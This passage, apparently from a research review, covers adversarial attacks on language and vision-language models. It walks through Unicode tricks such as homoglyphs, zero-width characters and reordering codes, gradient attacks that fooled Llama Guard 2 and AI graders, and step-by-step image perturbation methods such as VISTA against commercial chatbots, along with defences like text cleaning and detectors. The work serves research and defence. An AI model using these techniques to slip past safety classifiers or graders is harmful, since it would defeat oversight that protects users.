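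Typing errors are often a weaker threat. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) found that current models can handle heavy noise in the letters, even when it badly disrupts how the text splits into tokens. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) compared how well open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters identify what a user wants from a single request. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost the least accuracy to typing errors, although they tried only one random set of errors. The requests were typically seven to twelve words long, so one misspelled word may obscure most of the information about what the user wants.

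Longer texts give a model more information to use. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested an automated system for scoring written responses and found almost no change in the average score until about 30% of the characters were wrong. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found that synonym swaps reduced a grader's reliability more than typing errors did, while paraphrasing whole answers made almost no difference. Some of the synonyms changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so the grader may have been right to mark those answers wrong.

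A student who wants a better mark can choose edits more carefully. *GradingAttack* (2026) describes an earlier attack that added adjectives and adverbs to wrong answers. Graders based on BERT and T5, another older language model, then accepted the answers, while human graders rarely noticed anything unusual. Language models that judge other models' answers have a similar weakness. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports an example in which a minimal change to the text raised a score from 9.3 to 10.0.

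Moderation models can be easy to fool when the attacker has their weights. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) used projected gradient descent on the embeddings of the user's text and fooled Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, on 1,609 of 2,000 examples. Attacks made for BERT and its successor RoBERTa rarely transferred to Llama Guard 2. The 80% success rate shows that small changes to the embeddings can often push an input across the classifier's decision boundary, but it doesn't show that a user could type text that has the same effect.

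### Attacks designed to go unnoticed

Some recent attacks search for changes that people won't notice. *AdvChar* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2025) replaces letters with similar-looking ones. It targets systems that show users which words led to a classification, and uses those explanations to find the most important words. It changes one word at a time and tries to keep the explanation similar, so that a person checking it sees nothing suspicious. The attack changed about two characters per text on average and succeeded up to 80% of the time, but only against older models such as BERT and GPT-2.

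SCALA, published in 2025, uses synonyms instead. Brucker reports in *Imperceptible Black-box Adversarial Perturbations* that SCALA changes fewer words and introduces fewer grammatical errors than competing attacks, and that fine-tuned language models remain vulnerable to it. Low error counts are only weak evidence that readers won't notice the changes. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, a grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people who compared them with the originals reported new errors in 40.6%.

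### Detecting altered text

An altered text often lies close to a decision boundary, and a detector can look for signs of this. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2026) hide a text's most important words one at a time and measure how far the vector for the whole text moves. A small neural network then uses these movements to decide whether someone has altered the text. The vectors of altered texts moved about 1.9 times as far as those of unaltered texts. Hiding random words gave almost the same ratio, so the whole text seems to be less stable, not just the replaced words.

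Tuck and Verma compared GPS with two earlier detectors, using RoBERTa and DeBERTa classifiers on IMDB, Yelp and AG's News. The table shows detection accuracy averaged over the six combinations of classifier and dataset. Half of the texts were altered, so guessing would give 50%.

| Attack | GPS | TextShield | Sharpness-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 92.9% | 85.4% | 84.9% |
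| TextFooler | 89.4% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 83.2% | 81.0% | 85.1% |

GPS was worst at detecting replacements that fit their context, and training it only on misspellings made it much worse at this. After this training, its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.943 on new misspellings but 0.649 on BERT-Attack. The version in the table also needs the classifier's gradients, so someone using a model through a company's interface would have to compute them on a substitute model.

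Accuracy near 90% would still produce many false alarms in ordinary use. If one text in 100 is altered, and the detector is right 90% of the time on both altered and ordinary texts, it flags 9 altered texts and 99 ordinary ones out of every 1,000, so only about 8% of its warnings are correct. The three attacks also date from 2018 to 2020 and were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about GPS could add its score to the search and reject any replacement that made the text look unstable.

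## Text that looks the same but is encoded differently

Readers can usually see a misspelling and may notice an odd synonym, but they can't see a change in how a text is stored. Under the Unicode standard, a computer stores each character as a number, called its code point. Screens show a shape, or glyph, for each code point, while a language model's tokenizer works from the numbers. Two strings that look identical to a person can therefore give a model different tokens.

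The Latin letter "a" has the code point U+0061, while the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it in most fonts has U+0430. Such lookalikes are called homoglyphs. Unicode also contains invisible characters, such as the zero-width space (U+200B), which marks a place where a line may break.

Most tokenizers start from single bytes and merge the pairs that were most common in a large collection of text. The letters of "cat" occur together so often that the word usually ends up as one token. If one of the letters is Cyrillic, or something invisible stands between them, the usual merges no longer apply. The exact split depends on the tokenizer, but it might look like this:

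| Stored characters | On screen | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| c, a, t | cat | "cat" |
| c, Cyrillic a, t | cat | "c", Cyrillic "a", "t" |
| c, zero-width space, a, t | cat | "c", zero-width space, "at" |

### Four ways to change text invisibly

Criminals used this gap before researchers studied it. According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), a security company found in 2018 that phishing emails were getting past Microsoft's Office 365 filters because their malicious links contained zero-width characters. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues tested four kinds of change on a wide range of language systems.

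| Change | What the attacker stores | Why the reader sees nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | A zero-width character inside or between words | The character has no glyph |
| Lookalike letter | A similar letter from another alphabet | The glyphs match in common fonts |
| Reordering codes | Letters in the wrong order, plus codes that control the direction of the text | The codes, which exist for mixing scripts such as English and Arabic, put the letters in the right order on screen |
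| Deletion code | An extra letter followed by a backspace | The display removes the letter |

The search needed only the system's outputs. It started with 32 random ways of placing the changes, combined them to produce new ones, and kept each new version that did at least as much damage as the one it replaced. After at most ten rounds, or roughly 350 queries, it returned the most damaging version. For translation, damage was the number of character edits needed to turn the original translation into the new one.

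One change made the vulnerable systems noticeably worse, and three made most of them practically useless. The targets included an English-to-French translation model from Facebook, Google Translate, Microsoft's translation service and two detectors of toxic comments. Up to five changes reduced the performance of IBM's toxicity detector by as much as 75%. Examples made for Google's translator also worked on Microsoft's, and vice versa, though this test covered only 20 sentences.

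Targeted attacks with five changes succeeded up to 80.0% of the time on a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. About a third of these attempts would have succeeded with no change, because one of the three target labels was always the correct label. Success reached 79.2% on a model that sorts text into six emotions and 90.2% on a model that finds names in text. For the name-finding model, an attack counted as a success if even one word received the target label.

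Invisible characters had no effect on the emotion classifier, the name finder or IBM's toxicity detector. Boucher and colleagues think this is most likely because the models' tokenizers dropped the characters. Deletion codes also have practical limits, since most programs don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, and most web browsers show traces of the codes.

### Chatbots and reasoning models

In *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, Boucher (2024) repeated the test on Bing's GPT-4 chatbot and Google's Bard, using altered titles of encyclopedia articles as prompts. When the titles contained reordering codes, both chatbots cited entirely different web sources. Lookalikes changed 93% of Bing's sources and all of Bard's, and zero-width characters changed between 18% and 37%. The encoding changes affected every letter of the title, so the results don't show whether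 one or three would have been enough.

Newer models handle invisible characters better, but the improvement varies by model. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* describes inserting invisible characters after every character of school maths problems to stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots. This turns "The" from one token into six. The table shows the share of problems that two models from 2025 solved.

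| Model | Unaltered | One insertion per character | Three insertions per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 95.6% | 57.5% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 70.6% |

The extra tokens cause far more of this damage than the broken words do. Without reasoning, Qwen3-30B solved 94.1% of the unaltered problems and 91.4% when the researchers split the clean text into single characters, but only 43.4% when they also added an invisible character after each character. The model still had enough information to solve many of the problems it had got wrong, since accuracy rose to 66.0% when the prompt told it to remove the noise and to 78.8% when the prompt included a worked example.

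Small models that answer in one step cannot rewrite the text before answering. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) tested Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between given options. When a zero-width space was added after every character, one version lost 72% of the answers it had previously got right. Across different edits, the loss was larger when the edit added more tokens. Fine-tuning on altered texts reduced the average loss from character edits only slightly, from 25% to 20%.

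Extra tokens can also make a text too long for a model to process in full. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), where texts were cut off after 512 tokens, 5.2% of ordinary texts exceeded the limit, compared with 87.3% of those with lookalike characters and 99.4% of those with zero-width spaces.

Lookalikes don't always fool models. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that replacing 5% of the characters with lookalikes, about 15 per text, got 13% of AI-written texts past a detector. Replacing 20% raised this to 41%, but replacing 30% did not raise it further. Chatbots can often work out which letter a lookalike stands for, but *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) gives an example of a "7" that people can read easily and Google's Gemini could not identify.

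People have also used the gap between visible and stored text to get around chatbots' safety training.

### The same characters, split differently

The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. "Cat" could be "cat", "ca" + "t", "c" + "at" or "c" + "a" + "t", and a word of n letters has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible splits. A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, so an attacker who can only type text can't use the other splits, but someone who runs the model themselves can feed it any tokens.

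*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, on questions from 20 benchmarks with the text split into tokens in unusual ways. The table shows the average share of their normal performance that the models kept.

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
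| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Some tasks even became easier. Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped in threes from the right, as people write them, instead of from the left.

The models seem to recognise the words but mistake the odd splits for misspellings. Llama repeated an oddly split word correctly 92.0% of the time. But when it had to choose the misspelled word from a pair where one had a real error and the other only an odd split, it was right 55.8% of the time, little better than guessing. The version without instruction tuning repeated words about as well, but such base models wrote replies full of errors, like "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues traced the better replies of instruction-tuned models to the first stage of that tuning, where a model learns to reply fluently whatever the style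 of the request.

This is good evidence that models don't depend on seeing familiar tokens. But the splits were random or fixed in advance, whereas an attacker would search for the most harmful split. The results may also not hold in other languages, since *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that robustness to unusual splits varies by language.

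### Cleaning the text first

One defence is to convert text to a standard form before it reaches the tokenizer. Unicode defines procedures for this, called normalisation forms, which rely on two kinds of equivalence described in *Data interference* (2025). Canonical equivalence covers different encodings of the same character, such as "é" stored as one code point or as "e" plus an accent. Compatibility equivalence also covers variants such as the wide Latin letters used in Japanese text. Neither covers the Latin and Cyrillic "a", which Unicode treats as different letters, so normalisation alone leaves most lookalikes in place.

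A fuller cleaning procedure has to deal with each kind of change separately. The one in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of AI-written text, works as follows:

1. Replace known lookalikes with ordinary Latin letters, using a table.
2. Replace curly quotation marks, long dashes and fractions with plain equivalents.
3. Separate accents from their letters, remove them, and normalise the result.
4. Remove all format characters, which include zero-width spaces and direction codes.
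5. Reduce repeated spaces to one.

Cleaning worked when the detector was in use, but cleaning the training texts as well removed the altered examples the detector could have learned from.

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested a similar cleaning procedure. Zero-width characters had made one detector label 98.5% of human-written texts as AI-written. Cleaning reduced this to 1.0% and restored 97% of the texts exactly. For lookalike characters, a table of 47 pairs brought the detection rates of nine detectors back to between 86% and 104% of their original values.

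Unicode's own, much longer list of confusable characters reversed 98.0% of the substitutions, compared with 61.8% for the shorter list. But it failed to restore detection, and it caused four of the nine detectors to wrongly flag more unaltered human texts. One likely reason is that the list is meant for checking whether two strings could be confused, so it also changes ordinary letters, such as "m" to "rn".

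Optical character recognition works without a list. The system draws the text as an image, and a second program reads the letters from it, so the model receives roughly what a person would see. In tests on Facebook's translation model, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used lookalikes. However, it takes extra computation, and it lowered the quality score for unaltered sentences by 6.2% because the program sometimes misread them.

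Cleaning can also damage legitimate text. Persian spelling uses a zero-width character inside many words, and Arabic or Hebrew mixed with English sometimes needs direction codes. Many emoji are several symbols joined by zero-width characters, so removing those characters splits a family emoji into separate people. Stripping accents changes the meaning of words in many languages, and the looser kind of normalisation turns "x²" into "x2". A table that replaces Cyrillic letters with Latin ones would leave ordinary Russian words in a mixture of the two alphabets.

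Boucher suggests a rule that would spare most of these languages. People often mix alphabets within a sentence but rarely within a word, so a system could convert or flag only the words that mix them. This rule would still miss lookalikes within one alphabet, such as a capital "I" in place of a lowercase "l".

These drawbacks may help explain why cleaning is far from universal. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) found that invisible characters survived six standard procedures for cleaning training data, and that the public versions of ChatGPT, Le Chat and DeepSeek did not filter them out.

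### Why preprocessing is partly to blame

Software without a neural network has the same weakness. When Boucher altered every page of a small encyclopedia, the search engine Elasticsearch could find almost none of them by their ordinary titles. Reordering codes can also mislead programmers. In an example from Trojan Source's *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, the codes make a program appear to check whether the user is an administrator, but the computer treats the check as a comment and ignores it.

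A cleaning step can also remove the problem completely for the changes it covers. If it turns the altered text and the original into the same string, any model will receive the same input for both, so the defense works regardless of the model's weights or decision boundaries.

No useful filter can give the same output for every two images that differ by at most one brightness step per pixel. A long series of such changes can turn a photograph of a bus into one of an ostrich, so the filter would have to give the same output for both, and in fact for every image. Text encodings are easier to handle because their variants usually form small, separate groups, such as the different ways of storing "é". Lookalikes are harder, since a lowercase "l" resembles both a capital "I" and the digit "1", and merging all three removes meaningful differences. Adding entries to a table of lookalikes therefore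 doesn't always improve it.

Preprocessing is only part of the problem, because some models handle the same uncleaned text much better than others. When one invisible character was inserted after every letter, DeepSeek-Reasoner lost about 6 percentage points and Qwen3-30B lost 38. It also isn't always clear which version of a text is correct. A reordering code can make a payment instruction for account 1234 appear on screen as one for account 2134, so a cleaning program has to choose between the stored number and the displayed one.

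## Perturbed images shown to vision-language models

A vision-language model, such as a chatbot that accepts photographs, gives an attacker the fine control of an image attack over a system that answers in words. An image typically reaches the language model in three steps:

1. An image encoder, usually a transformer, cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with patches of 14 × 14 gives 16 × 16 = 256 vectors.
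2. A smaller network, the projector, converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for its token embeddings.
3. The software places the converted vectors beside the embeddings of the user's question, and the language model processes them together.

The language model receives only the encoder's vectors, not the pixels, so if a perturbation makes the vectors for a dog resemble those for a pizza, the model has no other information about the picture to compare them with. The vectors change smoothly with the pixels, so the gradient methods used on image classifiers work here too. The attacker has less control than Fort had when writing directly into a model's embeddings, because the attacker can reach only the vectors that the encoder produces for images within the perturbation budget.

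### Pulling one picture towards another

NVIDIA's traffic-light attack computed gradients through the whole of PaliGemma 2 to favour one word. An attacker can save most of that work by attacking only the encoder. Let E(x) be the encoder's vector for the original image, and let x_t be a picture of whatever the model should see instead. The attacker looks for the perturbation that maximises

cos(E(x + δ), E(x_t)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

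where cos is the cosine similarity. Projected gradient descent can solve this approximately. Some encoders, such as CLIP, come with a matching text encoder T, and the attacker can then replace E(x_t) with T(c), the vector for a caption c.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research found target images work better than target captions. But a single image shows only one version of the target, such as a particular dog in a particular garden. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates many pictures from the caption, keeps those that match it best, and maximises a weighted average of the perturbed image's similarities to them.

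In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked the encoders of four small open models. The encoders held 1.6% to 18% of the models' parameters. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an attack on the encoder took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the whole model had not succeeded after more than 20 minutes.

Researchers paired 1,000 photographs with randomly chosen targets and let each pixel value change by up to 5% of its range, or about 13 of 255 levels. The altered photograph produced a description of the target 41.2% of the time on Granite-Vision, 26.4% on FastVLM, 9.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2.0% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Making the description wrong, without having to match the target, succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model. The search ran for only 50 steps, so the 2.0% may reflect a weak attack rather than a robust encoder. Quadrupling the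 budget didn't raise that rate.

### Transfer to closed models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their leading models, so outsiders can't compute gradients for them. Most attacks on these models therefore depend on transfer, in which images made to fool open models also fool closed ones. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that perturbations made for one network could fool others trained on different data. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained a substitute network on the answers of classifiers hosted by companies, then used it to fool those classifiers. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that targeted examples made on one network rarely produced the chosen label on another, but did so much more often when made on several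 networks at once.

Researchers have since published more than a hundred transfer attacks, often tested under different conditions. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared these attacks on the same 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows how often untargeted perturbations made on a ResNet-50 fooled that network and three others. ViT is a vision transformer, and the others are convolutional networks.

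| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| Momentum and gradients from nearby images | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubled the success rate on ResNet-50 but reduced it on every other network, because the extra steps fitted the perturbation to ResNet-50's peculiarities. Adding momentum, which keeps a running average of past gradients, reversed this drop. Three newer methods averaged 31% to 36% over all the networks and defences tested, below the 38.3% for momentum alone.

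### Why attackers use several encoders

Averaging gradients helps because it keeps what they have in common. Zhao and colleagues write each gradient as g_k = μ + ξ_k, where μ is the shared part and ξ_k is specific to one view of the image. If the specific parts have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance left after averaging K gradients is at most

σ²/K + (K − 1)ρσ²/K.

If the specific parts of ten gradients are uncorrelated, the variance of their average is 0.1σ². If those parts have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 0.28σ², and using a hundred gradients lowers it only to about 0.21σ².

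Zhao and colleagues apply this to different crops of the same image. Vision transformers divide an image along a fixed grid, so even a small shift in the crop changes what falls into each patch. The gradients of two crops pointed in almost unrelated directions even when the crops overlapped heavily. Averaging ten crops at each step made the direction of the attack steadier.

Averaging over several encoders works in the same way, favouring perturbations that exploit features the encoders share. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) raised an attack's average success rate on six open vision-language models from 61.6% to 72.6% by using five encoders instead of three. One of the five encoders came from an earlier version of one of the six models, but success rose on the other five models too. Using five encoders took about 16 times as much computation.

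### Asking the target instead

An attacker can also query the closed model repeatedly and estimate the gradient from its answers. The attacker adds a small random change u to the image, measures how much closer the new description is to the target's, and moves along u in proportion to the improvement. Each query measures only one direction out of 150,528. Even with exact measurements, the average of 800 such estimates would typically have a cosine similarity of only about √(800/150,528) ≈ 0.07 with the true gradient. Real measurements are much coarser because a chatbot returns words rather than logits.

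Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested an older attack of this kind with about 800 queries per image. It succeeded on at most 3% of images for each of three commercial models. Their own attack, VISTA, uses queries only to decide which parts of the image to change:

1. Cover a patch of the image with a grey square.
2. Ask the model for a description, ask whether it sees the target, and ask again with a prompt that suggests the target is there.
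3. Score the patch by how much the answers change and how readily the model accepts the target.
4. Repeat this for 40 patches, which takes 121 queries including one for the uncovered image.
5. Run a transfer attack on eight open encoders, allowing larger changes in the patches with high scores.

Queries to the target model cost 15 to 21 cents per image. An attacker can avoid them by querying an open model, Qwen3-VL, instead.

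### The record on commercial models

*M-Attack*, introduced in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), uses several encoders to match random crops of the original image to random crops of the target image. It fooled GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 more than 90% of the time. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy later tested it on 100 image pairs with a budget of 16/255, and it succeeded on 96% of the pairs against GPT-5, 81% against Gemini-3.5-Flash and 9% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the same three models, VISTA reached 93%, 81% and 64% without querying the target model, and 97%, 85% and 70% with queries. Differences of a few points mean little with 100 pairs, so VISTA was a clear improvement only on Claude.

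Results differ on newer models. Zhao and colleagues improved M-Attack by averaging crops and adding pictures similar to the target, which raised its success rate from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol, from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. In November 2026, Shahgir and colleagues tested three models with 1,000 pairs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They trained a small network, SPARK, to propose a starting perturbation, then refined it with 300 gradient steps on five encoders. The attack succeeded on 36.8% of the pairs for GPT-6.1 Sol, 50.7% for Gemini 4 Argon and 72.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. On ObjectNet, a different collection of photographs, the rates were 17.3%, 36.1% and 49.6%, in the same order.

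Both teams found the newer Claude models easier to fool than the newer GPT models, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 was harder to fool than GPT-5. This may be because the newer Claude models' encoders resemble the public ones more closely, but outsiders can't check this. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released even newer models, and versions differ too much to assume that the same rates apply to them.

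### What counts as success

In these experiments, an attack usually succeeds if a model describes the altered image much as it describes the target image. Another model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Shahgir and colleagues required a score of at least 0.5, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy required only 0.3. The table shows how much VISTA's results with queries depend on this threshold and on the perturbation budget.

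| Budget | Similarity required | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.3 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 0.3 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 16/255 | 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 16/255 | 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |

Although the threshold is lenient, its results mostly matched human judgment. Three people judged 300 of the answers without seeing the scores, and their majority verdict agreed with the automatic one 93.7% of the time. Weak attacks scored close to zero under the same rule, so unrelated pictures rarely pass by chance. But the descriptions often matched the target only loosely. With GPT-5, 91% of descriptions contained at least one of three keywords for the target, and only 22% contained all three.

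An attack's measured success rate also depends on the judge. When Shahgir and colleagues replaced their judge, Qwen3.8-27B, with GPT-6.1 Terra, the average success rate on the six open models rose from 76.2% to 85.3% for the same descriptions. A comparison between two attacks under one judge is therefore more reliable than either attack's success rate.

### Are the changes invisible?

Most of the high success rates come from a budget of 16/255, which allows changes that someone would probably notice. VISTA's perturbations changed pixel values by about 7 steps out of 255 on average. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe the altered images as indistinguishable from the originals, but the people in their study judged the models' answers, not the images. Zini and colleagues also call their changes imperceptible, although their largest budget allowed 51 steps.

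The attacks were much weaker at smaller budgets, where the changes are more likely to be invisible. Shahgir and colleagues' method, using three encoders, succeeded on 69.0% of pairs for the open models at 16/255 but on 25.4% at 8/255. The main exception is GPT-5, on which VISTA still succeeded 82% of the time at 8/255 under the lenient threshold. The evidence that invisible changes can make the newest commercial models describe a chosen scene is therefore much weaker than the headline rates suggest.

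### Different questions about the same image

An image altered to force a particular reply can fail when the user asks a different question. Wang, Liu and colleagues (*Attention Hijacking*, 2026) altered images so that open models would answer an ordinary question with a fixed reply, such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with it". They had full access to the models and limited the perturbation to 16/255. On InternVL-2.5, projected gradient descent succeeded 92.8% of the time with the question used to make the perturbation, 34.1% with a reworded question and 3.5% with an unrelated one.

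The reply's tokens still attended more to the image than to the text when the attack worked on a new question, but not when it failed. Wang and colleagues therefore added a penalty whenever average attention to the image tokens was less than 1.5 times that to the text tokens. Success on unrelated questions rose to 95.7%. In a separate test, removing the penalty reduced the success rate from 99.6% to 14.0%, so the change in attention seems to be a cause of the improvement.

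Attacks on the encoder depend less on the prompt's wording because they change how the encoder represents the image rather than targeting one particular reply. VISTA's success rates varied by at most three percentage points across four prompts, but all four asked for descriptions, so the test doesn't cover questions about small details.

Extended thinking doesn't help much either. Without querying the target, VISTA succeeded on 60% of pairs when Claude Sonnet 4.6 used extended thinking and 64% when it didn't. However, the average similarity with extended thinking was only 0.27, so the successful cases averaged at most 0.45.

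### Compression, resizing and blurring

Websites often compress or resize uploaded pictures, which could destroy a delicate pattern. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested this on GPT-5 with 50 images, again using a threshold of 0.3.

| Treatment before GPT-5 receives the image | VISTA's success |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| JPEG compression, three quality levels | 90–96% |
| Resizing to 512 or 768 pixels | 94–96% |
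| Added random noise | 68% |
| Median filter | 64% |
| Averaging neighbouring pixels | 56% |

Compression and resizing made no clear difference, since each image accounts for two percentage points. Blurring helped more, but 56% of the attacks still worked. An attacker who expected blurring could include it in the gradient calculation, so this result probably overstates blurring's value as a defence.

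Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 altered images through the three companies' ordinary websites and report a 92% success rate. This is hard to reconcile with the 79% average for the same attack in their main test, and they don't explain how they selected the images. The result does show that the websites' processing doesn't reliably remove the perturbations.

### When a model acts on what it sees

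A wrong description matters more when software acts on it. NVIDIA's altered image of a red traffic light made PaliGemma 2 answer "go", and the same method could make it answer "eject", which the designers of a driving system might never have planned for. Software that accepts only "stop" or "go" would reject "eject" but still accept the wrong "go".

An attacker rarely controls every pixel that a camera records, so NVIDIA also optimised small, sticker-like patches and left the rest of the image unchanged. These patches needed almost pixel-perfect placement and were unlikely to work as real stickers. Training a patch on randomly moved, rotated and brightened versions of the scene can make it more robust. Screenshots are easier to attack because light and camera angle don't affect them. An advertiser, for example, controls an exact rectangle of the web page that an AI agent reads.

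Physical attacks are possible despite these difficulties. Zini and colleagues cite a 2024 study of vision-language models for driving, in which adversarial perturbations made vehicles leave their intended path in 70% of physical trials.

### Protecting pictures from automated reading

People can use the same perturbations to stop machines from reading their images. Shahgir and colleagues mention making CAPTCHAs harder for bots, hiding faces from recognition software, and discouraging companies from training on artists' work. Someone posting a photograph doesn't know which model will process it, so this protection also depends on the perturbation transferring between models.

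Without further gradient steps, SPARK needs about 1/150 of the computation of one standard attack, which matters for large collections. Used this way, it succeeded on 53.4% of pairs for the six open models when the photographs showed familiar categories, but on only 19.9% for ObjectNet. These figures may understate its value for protection, because they count only images that a model mistook for the chosen target, while a photographer would be satisfied with any wrong reading.

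Perturbations that protect pictures are harder to keep effective than those used in attacks. An attacker can make a new perturbation when a company updates its model, but a published picture keeps its old one. Anyone collecting pictures can also blur them first or try several models, and only one attempt needs to work.

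## What people see in perturbed images

People may not notice a perturbation, they may notice it but still name the picture correctly, or it may not influence them. Researchers often conflate these claims, but an adversarial example only requires that people still name the picture correctly. For example, a sticker in the corner of a photograph is easy to see but may not change anyone's answer. People might also be influenced by a change too faint for them to notice.

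### Equal norms, unequal visibility

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, had people strengthen a perturbation step by step until they could just see it. The results cover 42 people and photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. In the cat picture, the median viewer noticed the perturbation at 35 steps out of 255 when it filled a rectangle of 8 × 12 pixels, and at 12 steps when it filled a square of 101 × 101 pixels. A change of 20 steps has the same ℓ∞ norm in both cases, but most viewers would see it in the square and miss it in the rectangle.

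A different norm could account for the number of pixels changed, so Sen and colleagues also compared perturbations that changed the same number of values by the same amount. Every norm gives these the same size, so none can capture how the location of a change affects whether people see it. Viewers noticed a change to 288 red values at 37 steps per value when the values lay around the cat's eyes, but only at 62 steps when they were scattered at random. Of the measures tested, the 3-norm, which cubes the changes instead of squaring them, came closest to matching what viewers noticed.

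Moving a picture one pixel to the right is practically invisible, but the change can have the largest possible ℓ∞ norm. If the picture is a black square 100 pixels wide on a white background, the shift turns one column of the square white and one column of the background black. With three colour channels, 2 × 100 × 3 = 600 numbers change by 1. The ℓ∞ norm is 1 and the ℓ2 norm is √600 ≈ 24, about twice the ℓ2 norm of changing every number in a 224 × 224 photograph by 8/255. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about slight rotations, and adds that a change with a small norm can remove an edge that people need to recognise the object.

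Large changes can also look natural. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), 598 workers saw an original photograph and an altered one for three seconds and picked the more realistic. They picked the altered one 47.6% of the time when the attack changed colours and 43.3% when it changed textures, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The altered pictures therefore looked realistic, though viewers may well have noticed that the two differed.

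### Distances that follow human judgement

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the norm with a distance called LPIPS, which compares two images by the activations they produce in a neural network:

1. Run both images through a classifier such as AlexNet and record every layer's activations.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of activations to length 1.
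3. Divide each layer's activations by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join the results into one long vector, φ(x), and compute d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

The original LPIPS also weights the activations to fit human similarity judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the weights because the distance works well without them.

In one study, people saw an original and an altered image for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether the two were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers on seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The share of "different" answers correlated at 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance. Even when computed with an untrained network, LPIPS matched people's answers better than the ℓ2 norm did.

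With LPIPS, a measure designed to match how people judge image similarity, one limit can cover pixel changes, slight warping and recolouring, which norms measure very differently. A network trained against attacks within an LPIPS limit classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five of the other kinds of attack tested. The figure was 12.3% for training with an ℓ2 limit and 0.5% for training with an ℓ∞ limit.

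The correlation of 0.94 is between averages for groups of images, so LPIPS may be much worse at predicting whether people will notice a change to a single image. Sen and colleagues also found that differences in a network's activations can be a poor measure of what people notice. For perturbations that viewers could only just see, the median distance in the last hidden layer of Inception v3 was 1.8 for scattered dots on the macaw and 13.6 for an adversarial perturbation. But the attack had targeted Inception v3, so a large change in that layer is to be expected. LPIPS avoids part of this problem by using every layer, usually from a network other than the one attacked. Reassuringly, the seven attacks also included two that searched for the most harmful change within an LPIPS limit.

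### Looking for the perturbation

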